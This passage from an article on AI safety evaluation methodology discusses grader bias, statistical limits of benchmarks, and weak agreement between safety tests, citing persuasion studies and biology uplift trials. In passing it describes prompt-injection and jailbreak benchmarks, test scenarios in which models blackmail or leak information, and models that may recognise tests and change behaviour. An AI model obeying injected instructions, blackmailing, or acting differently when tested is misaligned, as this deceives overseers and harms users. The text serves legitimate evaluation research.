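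The 98% figure is for near-identical answers that differed in little else. The second test was closer to normal use: graders compared answers from two different models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant applied each change to all of one model's answers. Adding an apology moved that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order moved it by up to 30. Fake sources lowered it by up to 8 points, while longer wording made little difference. These effects are much smaller, but a 15-point shift can easily reverse the ranking of two models, and a developer could produce one by training a model to apologise more.

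Checking a grader against human labels might not reveal this problem. Models often apologise when they refuse, so most of the safe answers in a labelled set may begin with an apology. A grader could agree with people on that set just by detecting apologies, then fail on a model that apologises but complies anyway. In the study, larger models generally agreed with people more than smaller ones did, but they were not consistently more robust. Evaluators therefore need to test accuracy and robustness separately. A robust grader can also be inaccurate. For example, a grader that flags every answer is perfectly robust but can't distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones.

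One possible remedy is a jury, in which several graders vote and the majority wins. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried a jury of the larger models, a jury of the smaller ones, and a jury of three models (Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) chosen partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. This last jury was the most robust, and much less sensitive to the changes than individual graders generally were. All three juries agreed with people about as well as the best single graders, or better. But apologies and the order of the answers still affected even the most robust jury.

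The results for individual graders suggest why. Voting can cancel out opposing biases, but two of the three jurors strongly favoured apologies in the first test, so they could outvote the neutral one.

All 11 graders are now old, and newer ones may handle apologies better. An evaluator can check a newer grader with little effort by adding an apology to a few hundred answers and grading them again. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking graders narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of which answer is safer, but did not test this.

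Outsiders often find it hard to check how robust a published score is. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results on AI models in general. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Where more than one organisation had reported a result for the same metric, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Without the settings, a reader cannot tell whether a difference comes from the model or from how someone ran the test.

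### Coverage: breadth, depth and what no failures can mean

An evaluation's coverage includes both its breadth, which is how many risks, kinds of user and conditions it includes, and its depth, which is how thoroughly it tests each one. For example, a benchmark with three questions on each of a hundred risks is broad but shallow, while a month of expert attacks on one cyber safeguard is deep but narrow.

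The number of trials limits which failure rates an evaluator can rule out. Suppose a model produces no harmful answers in 300 independent trials, and the grading is perfect. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Higher rates would make this result even less likely, so at 95% confidence the evaluator can rule out rates above about 1%, but not rates below it. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Over a million similar requests, a 1% failure rate would mean about 10,000 harmful answers.

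The requirement that trials be independent is hard to meet. If the 300 trials consist of 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of a request alike, the evaluator effectively has 30 trials and the upper limit is about 9.5%. Imperfect grading also weakens the result. If the grader catches only a fifth of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, 300 trials without a flag are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 5%.

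The limit also applies only to the conditions that the evaluator sampled. If all 300 requests were single messages in English from users who gave up after one refusal, the limit does not cover long conversations, other languages or persistent attackers. More trials of the same kind would lower the limit for the sampled conditions but provide no evidence about the others.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found large gaps in coverage. They sorted the benchmarks by how well people understand the risks being tested:

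| What the benchmark examines | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of attacks | 170 |
| New forms of risks that people anticipate but do not fully understand | 33 |
| Problems documented in other research but rarely treated as safety issues | 5 |
| Risks that nobody had anticipated | 2 |

The test conditions are also narrow. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 rely on single-turn exchanges and 186 use fixed data. Only 72 document their blind spots.

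Yu and colleagues also found that most of the benchmarks, 166, rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which don't measure how severe each failure is. On a pass-or-fail test, a model that insults a user once can have the same failure rate as a model that gives one user a working recipe for a nerve agent. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

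The review counts benchmarks, so it does not show that safety evaluation as a whole ignores unfamiliar risks. A fixed set of questions is a poor way to find risks nobody has thought of, and open-ended red teaming and monitoring suit that task better. A benchmark can also measure a known risk very well. The danger is that a developer will run many benchmarks from the first row of the table and present the number of tests as evidence of broad coverage.

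Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when designing bridges. The margin is sensible, but a failure rate isn't always a lower bound. In the earlier example, the grader's estimate was 6.7% when the true rate was 2%, and a benchmark of only hostile requests will produce more failures than ordinary use. Evaluators should first correct the errors they can measure, then add a margin for conditions they did not test.

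### Three standards on one budget

With unlimited money, a developer could improve all three standards together. On a fixed budget, more of one usually means less of another. Suppose the developer of the model in the grading example can afford human labels for 3,000 harmless answers, which it will use to estimate the grader's false-alarm rate. The true rate of harmful answers is 2% throughout. The margins below include only the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate:

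| How the developer spends 3,000 labels | Labels per estimate | Margin on the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| One risk, one kind of answer | 3,000 | about ±0.9 points |
| Ten risks, one kind of answer | 300 | about ±2.8 points |
| Ten risks, with plain, apologetic and attack-distorted answers checked separately | 100 | about ±4.9 points |

The first plan gives a useful estimate for one risk. The second covers ten risks, but each margin of error is wider than the rate being estimated. The third also checks whether the grader makes different errors on different kinds of answer, which leaves the estimates too rough to tell 2% from 6%. The developer could use fewer labels by assuming that the grader's error rates are the same everywhere, but that assumption failed in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

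That study had to make a similar choice. Its data came from a benchmark with 400 harmful requests, but labelling answers to all of them for every combination of attack and model would have left too few samples per combination. The researchers therefore chose 100 requests at random so that they could cover more attacks and models. They also released a benchmark restricted to behaviours that automated graders judge more consistently. This improves accuracy but reduces coverage, because it leaves out real harms that are hard to grade. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

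Robustness and coverage can conflict even when an evaluation is well funded. Bordes and colleagues note that a fixed set of questions makes results comparable over time, but that developers may end up optimising their models for it. Regularly replacing the questions reduces this problem and adds new conditions, but makes it harder to tell whether a change in scores comes from the model or the test.

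The best compromise between accuracy, robustness and coverage depends on the evaluation's purpose. Bordes and colleagues observe, for example, that standardisation matters more in tests for choosing between models, while caution matters more in tests for deployment. Kuhn thought that no single algorithm could settle such choices between scientific theories, and the definitions of the three standards don't provide one for evaluations.

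### Validity as an entry condition

Validity is best treated separately from accuracy, robustness and coverage. Those three describe how well an evaluation measures something, which is of little help if it measures the wrong thing. For example, the supposed sycophancy questions that Gringras replaced tested knowledge of computer science, and they would still have done so if an evaluator had scored them perfectly, used several graders and translated them into 20 languages.

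Suppose a reviewer gives evaluations marks out of ten for accuracy, robustness, coverage and validity, then averages the marks. The sycophancy questions might get 10, 10, 10 and 0, for an average of 7.5. They would beat a relevant test that got 7 for everything. To avoid this, the reviewer can require a result to reach a minimum standard of validity for a claim before counting its other merits.

Kuhn listed consistency alongside simplicity and his other values, but Norton points out that a theory that contradicts itself cannot be true. Scientists who find a contradiction discard or repair the theory, even if it is otherwise simple and fruitful. An evaluator can likewise discard or repair a test that measures the wrong thing.

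The parallel is imperfect because validity comes in degrees. A theory either contradicts itself or it doesn't, but a laboratory stand-in task can be a better or worse guide to work with a real virus. Someone has to decide how valid a test must be, and competent evaluators may disagree. An entry condition can also be too strict. If evaluators accepted only tests that closely resembled a real attack, they might have no evidence on biological risk.

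These are good reasons to set the minimum separately for each claim, and to let validity affect a result's weight once the result has met that minimum. The 98% refusal rate in the virology example would not meet the minimum for the claim that the model cannot help a beginner grow a virus, however many extra wordings were tested.

Evaluators need to check the condition for the metric and the grader as well as for the questions. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a toxicity score roughly halves, from 0.48 to 0.23, but nobody has shown that users would encounter half as much harm. The grader may also be using a different definition of harm from the evaluator's. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models as safety graders and found that they mostly applied their usual standard of safety, even when instructed to use another. A hospital that wants frank answers about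 lethal drug doses could write this into the grader's instructions and still get scores based on the grader's usual standard. To check for this, hospital staff would need to label some of the answers themselves and compare their labels with the grader's.

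## Whether evaluations of the same safety property agree

A hospital can check a safety grader against labels that its own staff write. Most safety properties have no such labels, because nobody knows how honest a model is or how readily it would help a criminal. Evaluators can still compare tests with each other. If two tests measure the same property, they should rank models in roughly the same order.

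Psychologists have long checked their tests this way, using two ideas that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out in 1959. A test has convergent validity if its results correlate strongly with those of other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if they correlate less strongly with those of tests of different properties. For example, a new anxiety questionnaire should agree with clinicians' ratings of anxiety. If it agrees just as well with a vocabulary test, it may be measuring how well people read.

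Two tests can also agree because they use the same method. Someone who tends to tick "strongly agree" will do so on both an anxiety questionnaire and a job satisfaction questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske therefore wanted researchers to measure several properties, each by several methods, to see whether results agree because they measure the same property or because they use the same method.

### Comparing two rankings

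Safety tests report their results on different scales, so researchers usually compare the order in which they place the models. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is +1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are exactly opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

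The scores below come from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. The score here is the share of harmless records that the model judges harmless. AgentHarm gives a model harmful tasks to carry out with software tools, and a higher score means the model completed less of the work.

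| Model | R-Judge score | R-Judge rank | AgentHarm score | AgentHarm rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 1 | 0.77 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 2 | 0.47 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 3 | 0.24 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | 4 | 0.81 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 5 | 0.89 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/120 = −0.6. With only five models, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, 35% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that models that are better at recognising harmless behaviour are also more willing to do harm.

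### Weak agreement within safety properties

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capability. They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's developers said it measured, which gave seven safety properties: refusal, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), bias, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and the detection of unsafe content.

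They then dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they could not trust. On four of these, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, a model's rank depended too much on whether it answered in the expected format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated Spearman's correlation between the two model rankings.

Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, agreed fairly consistently, but the average correlation between benchmarks for the same safety property was 0.29 lower. Many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. A developer that switched from one bias benchmark to another could therefore get an unrelated or even partly reversed ranking of models.

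The same pattern appeared in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues tried to predict which questions a model would get right, first from a single ability score for both benchmarks, then from a separate score for each. They scored the predictions on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Separate ability scores improved the predictions by 0.012 when the two benchmarks measured the same capability, and by 0.032 when they measured the same safety property.

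*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* catalogues 40 benchmarks and includes an experiment with 12 models and four of those benchmarks. In AgentHarm, the user makes the harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, an attack called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints under pressure to meet a performance target.

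The researchers used Kendall's W to compare all four rankings at once. They added each model's four ranks. If the benchmarks agree perfectly, the totals run from 4 for the model ranked first to 48 for the one ranked last. If the rankings offset each other completely, every model's total is 26. W is the variance of the totals divided by their largest possible variance, so it runs from 0 to 1.

They found a W of 0.10. This is lower than it may look, because unrelated rankings don't give a W of zero on average. If m is the number of benchmarks and r the average Spearman correlation between pairs of them, then without ties

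W = (1 + (m − 1) × r) / m

For four unrelated rankings, r averages 0 and W averages 0.25. A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2, so the benchmarks disagreed slightly more than unrelated rankings usually would. Unrelated rankings would give a W at least this high 94% of the time (p = 0.94). They would give a lower W about 6% of the time, which is too often to conclude that the benchmarks truly oppose each other.

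This result is unsurprising because the four benchmarks test three different kinds of risk. Each benchmark may still measure its own kind well. But a company that tests its agent on only one of them and calls the result "agent safety" tells customers little about the other two kinds of risk.

### When the method shapes the ranking

Bias scores can agree because they come from the same benchmark, even when they measure different biases. Desai and colleagues compared gender and race bias scores across several benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured gender bias well, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark than between different benchmarks' scores for the same type of bias.

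They also examined whether benchmarks agree because they score answers in the same way. Some use multiple choice, some match short answers to a key, and others have a language model grade free text. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the researchers used a regression to predict how well two benchmarks' rankings would agree, based on whether they tested the same property and whether they used the same scoring format. Format was the better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for property. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and testing the same property no longer helped predict agreement.

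In these figures, it is hard to separate the effect of a benchmark's format from the effect of what it tests, because the benchmarks graded by a language model all test refusal, and only one refusal benchmark uses another format. That benchmark, the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the free-text refusal tests. This result fits the idea that format affects the rankings, but it comes from one benchmark, and picking the safer answer from a list may be a different skill from refusing to write a harmful one.

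Benchmarks could also agree because they share a grader that makes errors. Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with a different grader and found almost no change in the results, so errors by the default grader are unlikely to explain the agreement.

The choice of metric can change a ranking even when the answers stay the same. R-Judge's main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds):

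F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 52.7% of the records were unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would therefore have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The model o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 0.702.

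Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsafe records and the share of harmless records that a model gets right. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A developer that wants an agent to monitor other agents should prefer this measure, because a monitor that raises the alarm every time is useless.

### Nine tests of persuasion

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine published methods for testing how persuasive a model is, using 15 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the model argues for an opinion. In others, it plays a con artist asking for money, or tries to get its conversation partner to say a secret codeword without noticing. Another language model usually plays the person to be persuaded.

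Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. One test gave unstable results, and the average correlation among the other eight was 0.25.

Noise lowers the correlation between two tests, so the researchers first measured how consistent each test was. They repeatedly split its items in half at random and compared the rankings from the two halves. The eight tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. If two tests have reliabilities a and b, dividing their correlation by √(a × b) estimates what it would be without noise. This correction raised the average correlation only to 0.29, so the tests were not all measuring the same thing, even though each was measuring something consistently.

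Refusals explained part of the disagreement. The researchers counted a refused attempt as zero persuasion, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play the codeword game at all. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

Some refusals were harder to spot. In the False Claim test, the model has to write a paragraph supporting a wrong answer to a factual question. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead. When it argued for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. Counting only the paragraphs that supported the claim raised False Claim's average correlation with the other tests from −0.26 to +0.38.

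A low score on such a test can therefore mean either that the model is bad at deceiving people or that it declines to try. Developers can tell which by testing a helpful-only version of the model, but most outside researchers can't.

Agreement also seemed to depend on the kind of persuasion tested. Five tests of open argument or ordinary requests had an average correlation of 0.56 with each other, compared with only 0.03 among the three reliable tests of manipulation. This division is plausible, but Dementaviciute and colleagues tried 18 ways of grouping the tests, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of attempts.

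### Safety scores and general capability

A safety test can also fail on discriminant validity by measuring a model's general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that many safety benchmarks ranked models in much the same order as a general capability score. A developer could therefore raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a more capable model, then announce progress on safety without having worked on it. Agreement between safety tests would also be weak evidence that they measure safety, because two tests can agree when both measure general capability.

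The 2026 studies support this worry for some tests. BBQ is a widely used benchmark for social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. According to their survey of recent releases, BBQ was the only bias benchmark that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

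The link between capability and safety scores varies by safety property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, Desai and colleagues found that more capable models tended to get worse safety scores. One reason may be that this group of tests includes WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for building weapons, on which knowing more counts as less safe. The WMDP results are also hard to interpret, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions and the researchers marked each refusal as a wrong answer.

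The correlation between a safety benchmark and capability can also depend on the metric. Wang and colleagues scored the same R-Judge answers with different metrics and compared the results with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was +0.76 for F1 and +0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only +0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless. A claim about whether R-Judge measures capability therefore means little unless it specifies the metric.

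Results can also depend on which models are tested. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to behave worse in the original group of 21 (ρ = −0.45). Capability and behavior were almost unrelated among 19 models that Wang and colleagues added later (ρ = +0.07). The two groups are too small to show that newer or different models behave differently, but it would have been premature to conclude from the first group that capability makes models behave worse in these scenarios.

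In the persuasion study, the correlation between test scores and model capability ranged from +0.90 for the test of arguing for an opinion to −0.57 for False Claim, which more capable models declined more often. Controlling for capability lowered the average agreement between the tests from 0.25 to 0.15. Agreement disappeared between some pairs of tests and increased between others.

Ren and colleagues' check is therefore worth running on every safety test, but a high correlation with general ability isn't always a flaw. Persuading people, for example, presumably takes some general ability. And a correlation near zero doesn't show that a test is valid, because random scores would also have one.

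### Faulty tests or a property with independent parts

Weak agreement might mean that some of the tests are faulty, or that every test works but the property has several parts that can vary independently. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, for which medical staff rate a newborn's heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour from 0 to 2 each and add up the ratings. A baby can have a normal heart rate and poor muscle tone, and nobody would conclude from this that the heart rate was measured badly. By contrast, two thermometers in the same bath should agree, and if they don't, at least one is wrong.

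Safety probably consists of several separate properties. For example, a model can refuse to help criminals and still obey an instruction hidden in an email. The clearest evidence is that Desai and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between scores for refusal and over-refusal, where higher scores mean better behaviour on both. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Researchers designed over-refusal tests because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score for refusal, and these tests do seem to measure something that refusal tests miss.

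Some of the weak agreement may also come from grouping tests of different abilities under one label. The privacy group includes one test of whether a model leaks email addresses and another of whether it judges the sensitivity of information as people do. There is no obvious reason a model that does well on one should do well on the other.

The explanation that tests disagree because they measure different parts of safety needs to lead to predictions that could turn out wrong. Otherwise, a developer with five bad tests could use it to explain any disagreement among them.

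If safety has separate parts, evaluators should be able to name them before seeing the results, and different tests of the same part should agree even if their methods differ. Wang and colleagues found one case where this held. Scores on AgentHarm and StrongREJECT were correlated (ρ = +0.72 after adjusting for capability). Both test whether a model complies with harmful requests, but AgentHarm uses tasks with software tools and StrongREJECT uses prompts alone, which Wang and colleagues disguised with known tricks for getting past refusals. The 95% interval was wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, and both tests used graders from OpenAI, which may have raised the correlation.

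AgentDojo and InjecAgent would be another good pair to compare, because both test resistance to prompt injection. But only five models in this study had AgentDojo scores, so the comparison was inconclusive.

If faulty measurement causes the disagreement, the results should change when evaluators change the method but not the content. They could give the same models the same requests as multiple-choice questions and as free text, or have two graders score the same answers. The bias scores seem to have this kind of problem, since they depended more on which benchmark was used than on which group of people the questions concerned. "Gender bias" may itself be several things, but that would not explain why a benchmark's scores for gender and race agree so well.

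Evaluators should also repeat each test, since two tests can't agree well if both give inconsistent results from run to run. They should record refusals separately from failed attempts. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe behaviour, so incompetence can raise a model's safety score.

Outcomes outside the test would be the best evidence that a safety property's components belong together. The Apgar score combines five signs because each can show that a baby needs help, whether or not the signs correlate. To justify a list of AI safety components in the same way, researchers would need to show that each one helps predict real harm, and they rarely have the records to do so.

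The persuasion study fits both explanations. Ability and willingness are separate parts that need separate scores, and a test that mixes them without reporting refusals measures neither well. Under either explanation, one score cannot replace the others, but the remedies differ. Faulty tests need to be repaired or removed, while tests of separate parts should all be kept, which leaves the problem of how to combine their scores.

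### What small panels of older models cannot show

Wang and colleagues at first took seriously a trade-off similar to the apparent one in the five-model example. The correlation between recognising harmless records and scoring well on AgentHarm was −0.64 with seven models, but +0.02 with 18. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

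In the published scores, the correlation between the two tests depends heavily on which models one picks. o3-mini, Nova Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B come in exactly the same order on both tests, which gives a correlation of +1. Across all 18 models the correlation is about zero, but it rises to about +0.7 without Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Haiku. These three have the best AgentHarm scores but classify most harmless records as unsafe. There is no good reason to exclude them, but a conclusion that depends so heavily on three old models is a poor basis for a theory.

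If two rankings of n models are unrelated, the standard error of their Spearman correlation is 1/√(n − 1), or about 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.14 for 53. A correlation of +0.02 across 18 models is therefore compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.5 in either direction. The evidence no longer supports a trade-off between the two abilities, but the study has not shown that they are unrelated.

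Even these figures are optimistic, because models from the same developer often share data and training methods. Leaving out one developer at a time moved the correlation for the 18 models to values between −0.22 and +0.39. Desai and colleagues had 53 models from only 31 families, so they calculated margins of error by resampling whole families.

Including weak models can also make tests seem to agree more than they do. In the persuasion study, the average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten smaller or older models that the researchers ran themselves and 0.00 among the five leading models. Most tests correctly identified the smallest models as bad at persuasion, but they disagreed about which of the leading models was most persuasive. Regulators care most about the leading models. Five models are too few to show how well the tests agree on leading models in general, but this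 result is a reason not to assume that agreement across a wide range of models will also hold among the leading ones.

Early models alone do not explain the weak agreement between safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the later models, at 0.38 compared with 0.21. But the later group includes many small models and few that were at the frontier when released, so the result provides little evidence about models that can recognise a test and change their behaviour.

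Rankings also leave out how safe the models are. If every model refuses between 99.0% and 99.8% of harmful requests, two tests could rank the models in opposite orders even though every model scores high on both. Two tests could also rank ten models in the same order even if all ten are too dangerous to release.

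## What a conflict between two methods can mean

Safety tests often rank the same models differently. An evaluator has a related problem when two methods seem to give opposite results for a single model.

Two results are in real conflict if they cannot both be true. Suppose two laboratories ask the same version of a model the same 322 virology questions, with the same settings and answer key, and get scores of 52% and 30%. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, so at least one laboratory has probably made a mistake. A conflict is only apparent if both results can be true, as when a model scores 52% with its safeguards off and zero with them on.

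Results that seem to conflict are often compatible but have been paraphrased carelessly. For example, someone might paraphrase "the model scored 52% on a virology test" as "the model can help people make viruses", and "few beginners finished the laboratory work" as "the model can't help people make viruses".

### Five checks before choosing a method

An evaluator can find out whether a conflict is real by asking five questions in this order:

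1. Do both methods measure the same construct?
2. Did both teams test the same object, meaning the same version of the model, with the same safeguards on or off?
3. Were the users and conditions the same?
4. Did both teams use the same scoring rule?
5. Did each study have enough statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting an effect of the size that matters?

The order of the checks matters because a mismatch found early can make the later ones pointless. For example, if two methods measure different properties, larger samples won't make their results agree. The evaluator needs to ask which method to trust only if the results pass all five checks and still disagree. An evaluator who starts with that question may discard a result that was correct about something else.

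Readers can easily miss that two evaluations tested different things. In April 2026, SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the VCT virology test, examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that it refused fewer harmful biology requests than GPT-5.4 had. But GPT-5.4's figure included refusals by its safety classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, and these were off for GPT-5.5. SecureBio rightly drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such requests in real use.

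Test conditions can differ between models even when every model gets the same prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's refusal training. Astra refused more of them than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the programs that wrote the prompts were instructed to break earlier GPT models, so the older models faced attacks tailored to them. OpenAI acknowledges this and warns that scores in its older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

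Evaluators often don't say who the intended user is. Zhang points out that automated tests, expert red teaming and uplift trials are based on different assumptions about the attacker. For example, a benchmark question written in a virologist's vocabulary represents an attacker who knows enough to ask it.

### High virology scores and a laboratory trial

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on VCT questions in their own specialities. A year later, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 tested by SecureBio scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. A score of 52% is better than it sounds, because a model gets a question right only if it picks out all the correct statements in a list.

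Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps a beginner in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

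The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Based on the five checks, the explanation seems more complicated than either the knowledge tests exaggerating the danger or the trial missing it.

The two methods test different things, since the VCT measures knowledge and the trial measured practical work. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique better than text does. But this difference does not fully explain the conflict, because in the DNA assembly task the models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents, which is a failure of knowledge.

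The two results also concern different models. The trial used models from mid-2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in its last two weeks. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about GPT-5.5.

The VCT has no users, because evaluators put the questions straight to the model. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of struggling cells might have helped the model diagnose the problem. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so the trial offers little evidence that more use alone would have helped.

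A better comparison is the uplift trial that found a roughly fourfold gain in accuracy. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based biology tasks, with models of roughly the same generation as in the laboratory trial. On the VCT, novices averaged 5.1% with internet search alone and 27.7% with models, while experts without models averaged 22.2%. Novices could therefore get a lot of expert knowledge from the models, though the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), interprets the two trials together as a sign that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

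The scoring rules differ as well. The full figure from Zhang and colleagues, 4.16, is an odds ratio. It divides one group's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the other group's odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, which is 3.4 times as high. Hong and colleagues mainly report risk ratios, which divide one success rate by the other. The two ratios can differ a lot when success is common. In their cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, which is a risk ratio of 1.25 but an odds ratio of about 1.8.

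### What the laboratory trial rules out

The trial had low statistical power because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The risk ratio for the main outcome was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling it. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

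Low power doesn't explain the whole gap between the two trials. If models had multiplied the odds of laboratory success by 4.16, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, a risk ratio of about 3.4, which is outside the interval. So the laboratory trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models helped beginners less with this work than with the computer tasks, but poor evidence that they didn't help at all.

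Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. Some of the details fit a modest benefit. People with AI models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the results for all 22 steps come from the same people, so they are not independent evidence. The estimate of 1.42 is also for one task, not a whole project, and its interval includes 1, meaning no effect.

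The trial surprised many experts mainly because so few beginners succeeded. In a companion study, biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would succeed without models and 27% with them. The observed rate with models was only 5.2%. However, the predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25, is inside the trial's interval. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but they may or may not have overestimated how much the models help.

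One of the people who ran the trial discusses its limits in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The trial might understate the real danger, because many people are slow to learn how to use a model well and outsiders may spend months building tools that make it more useful. But the work was also easier than a real attempt would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project. This would raise success rates in both groups, so it's hard to say how it affects the ratio between the two rates.

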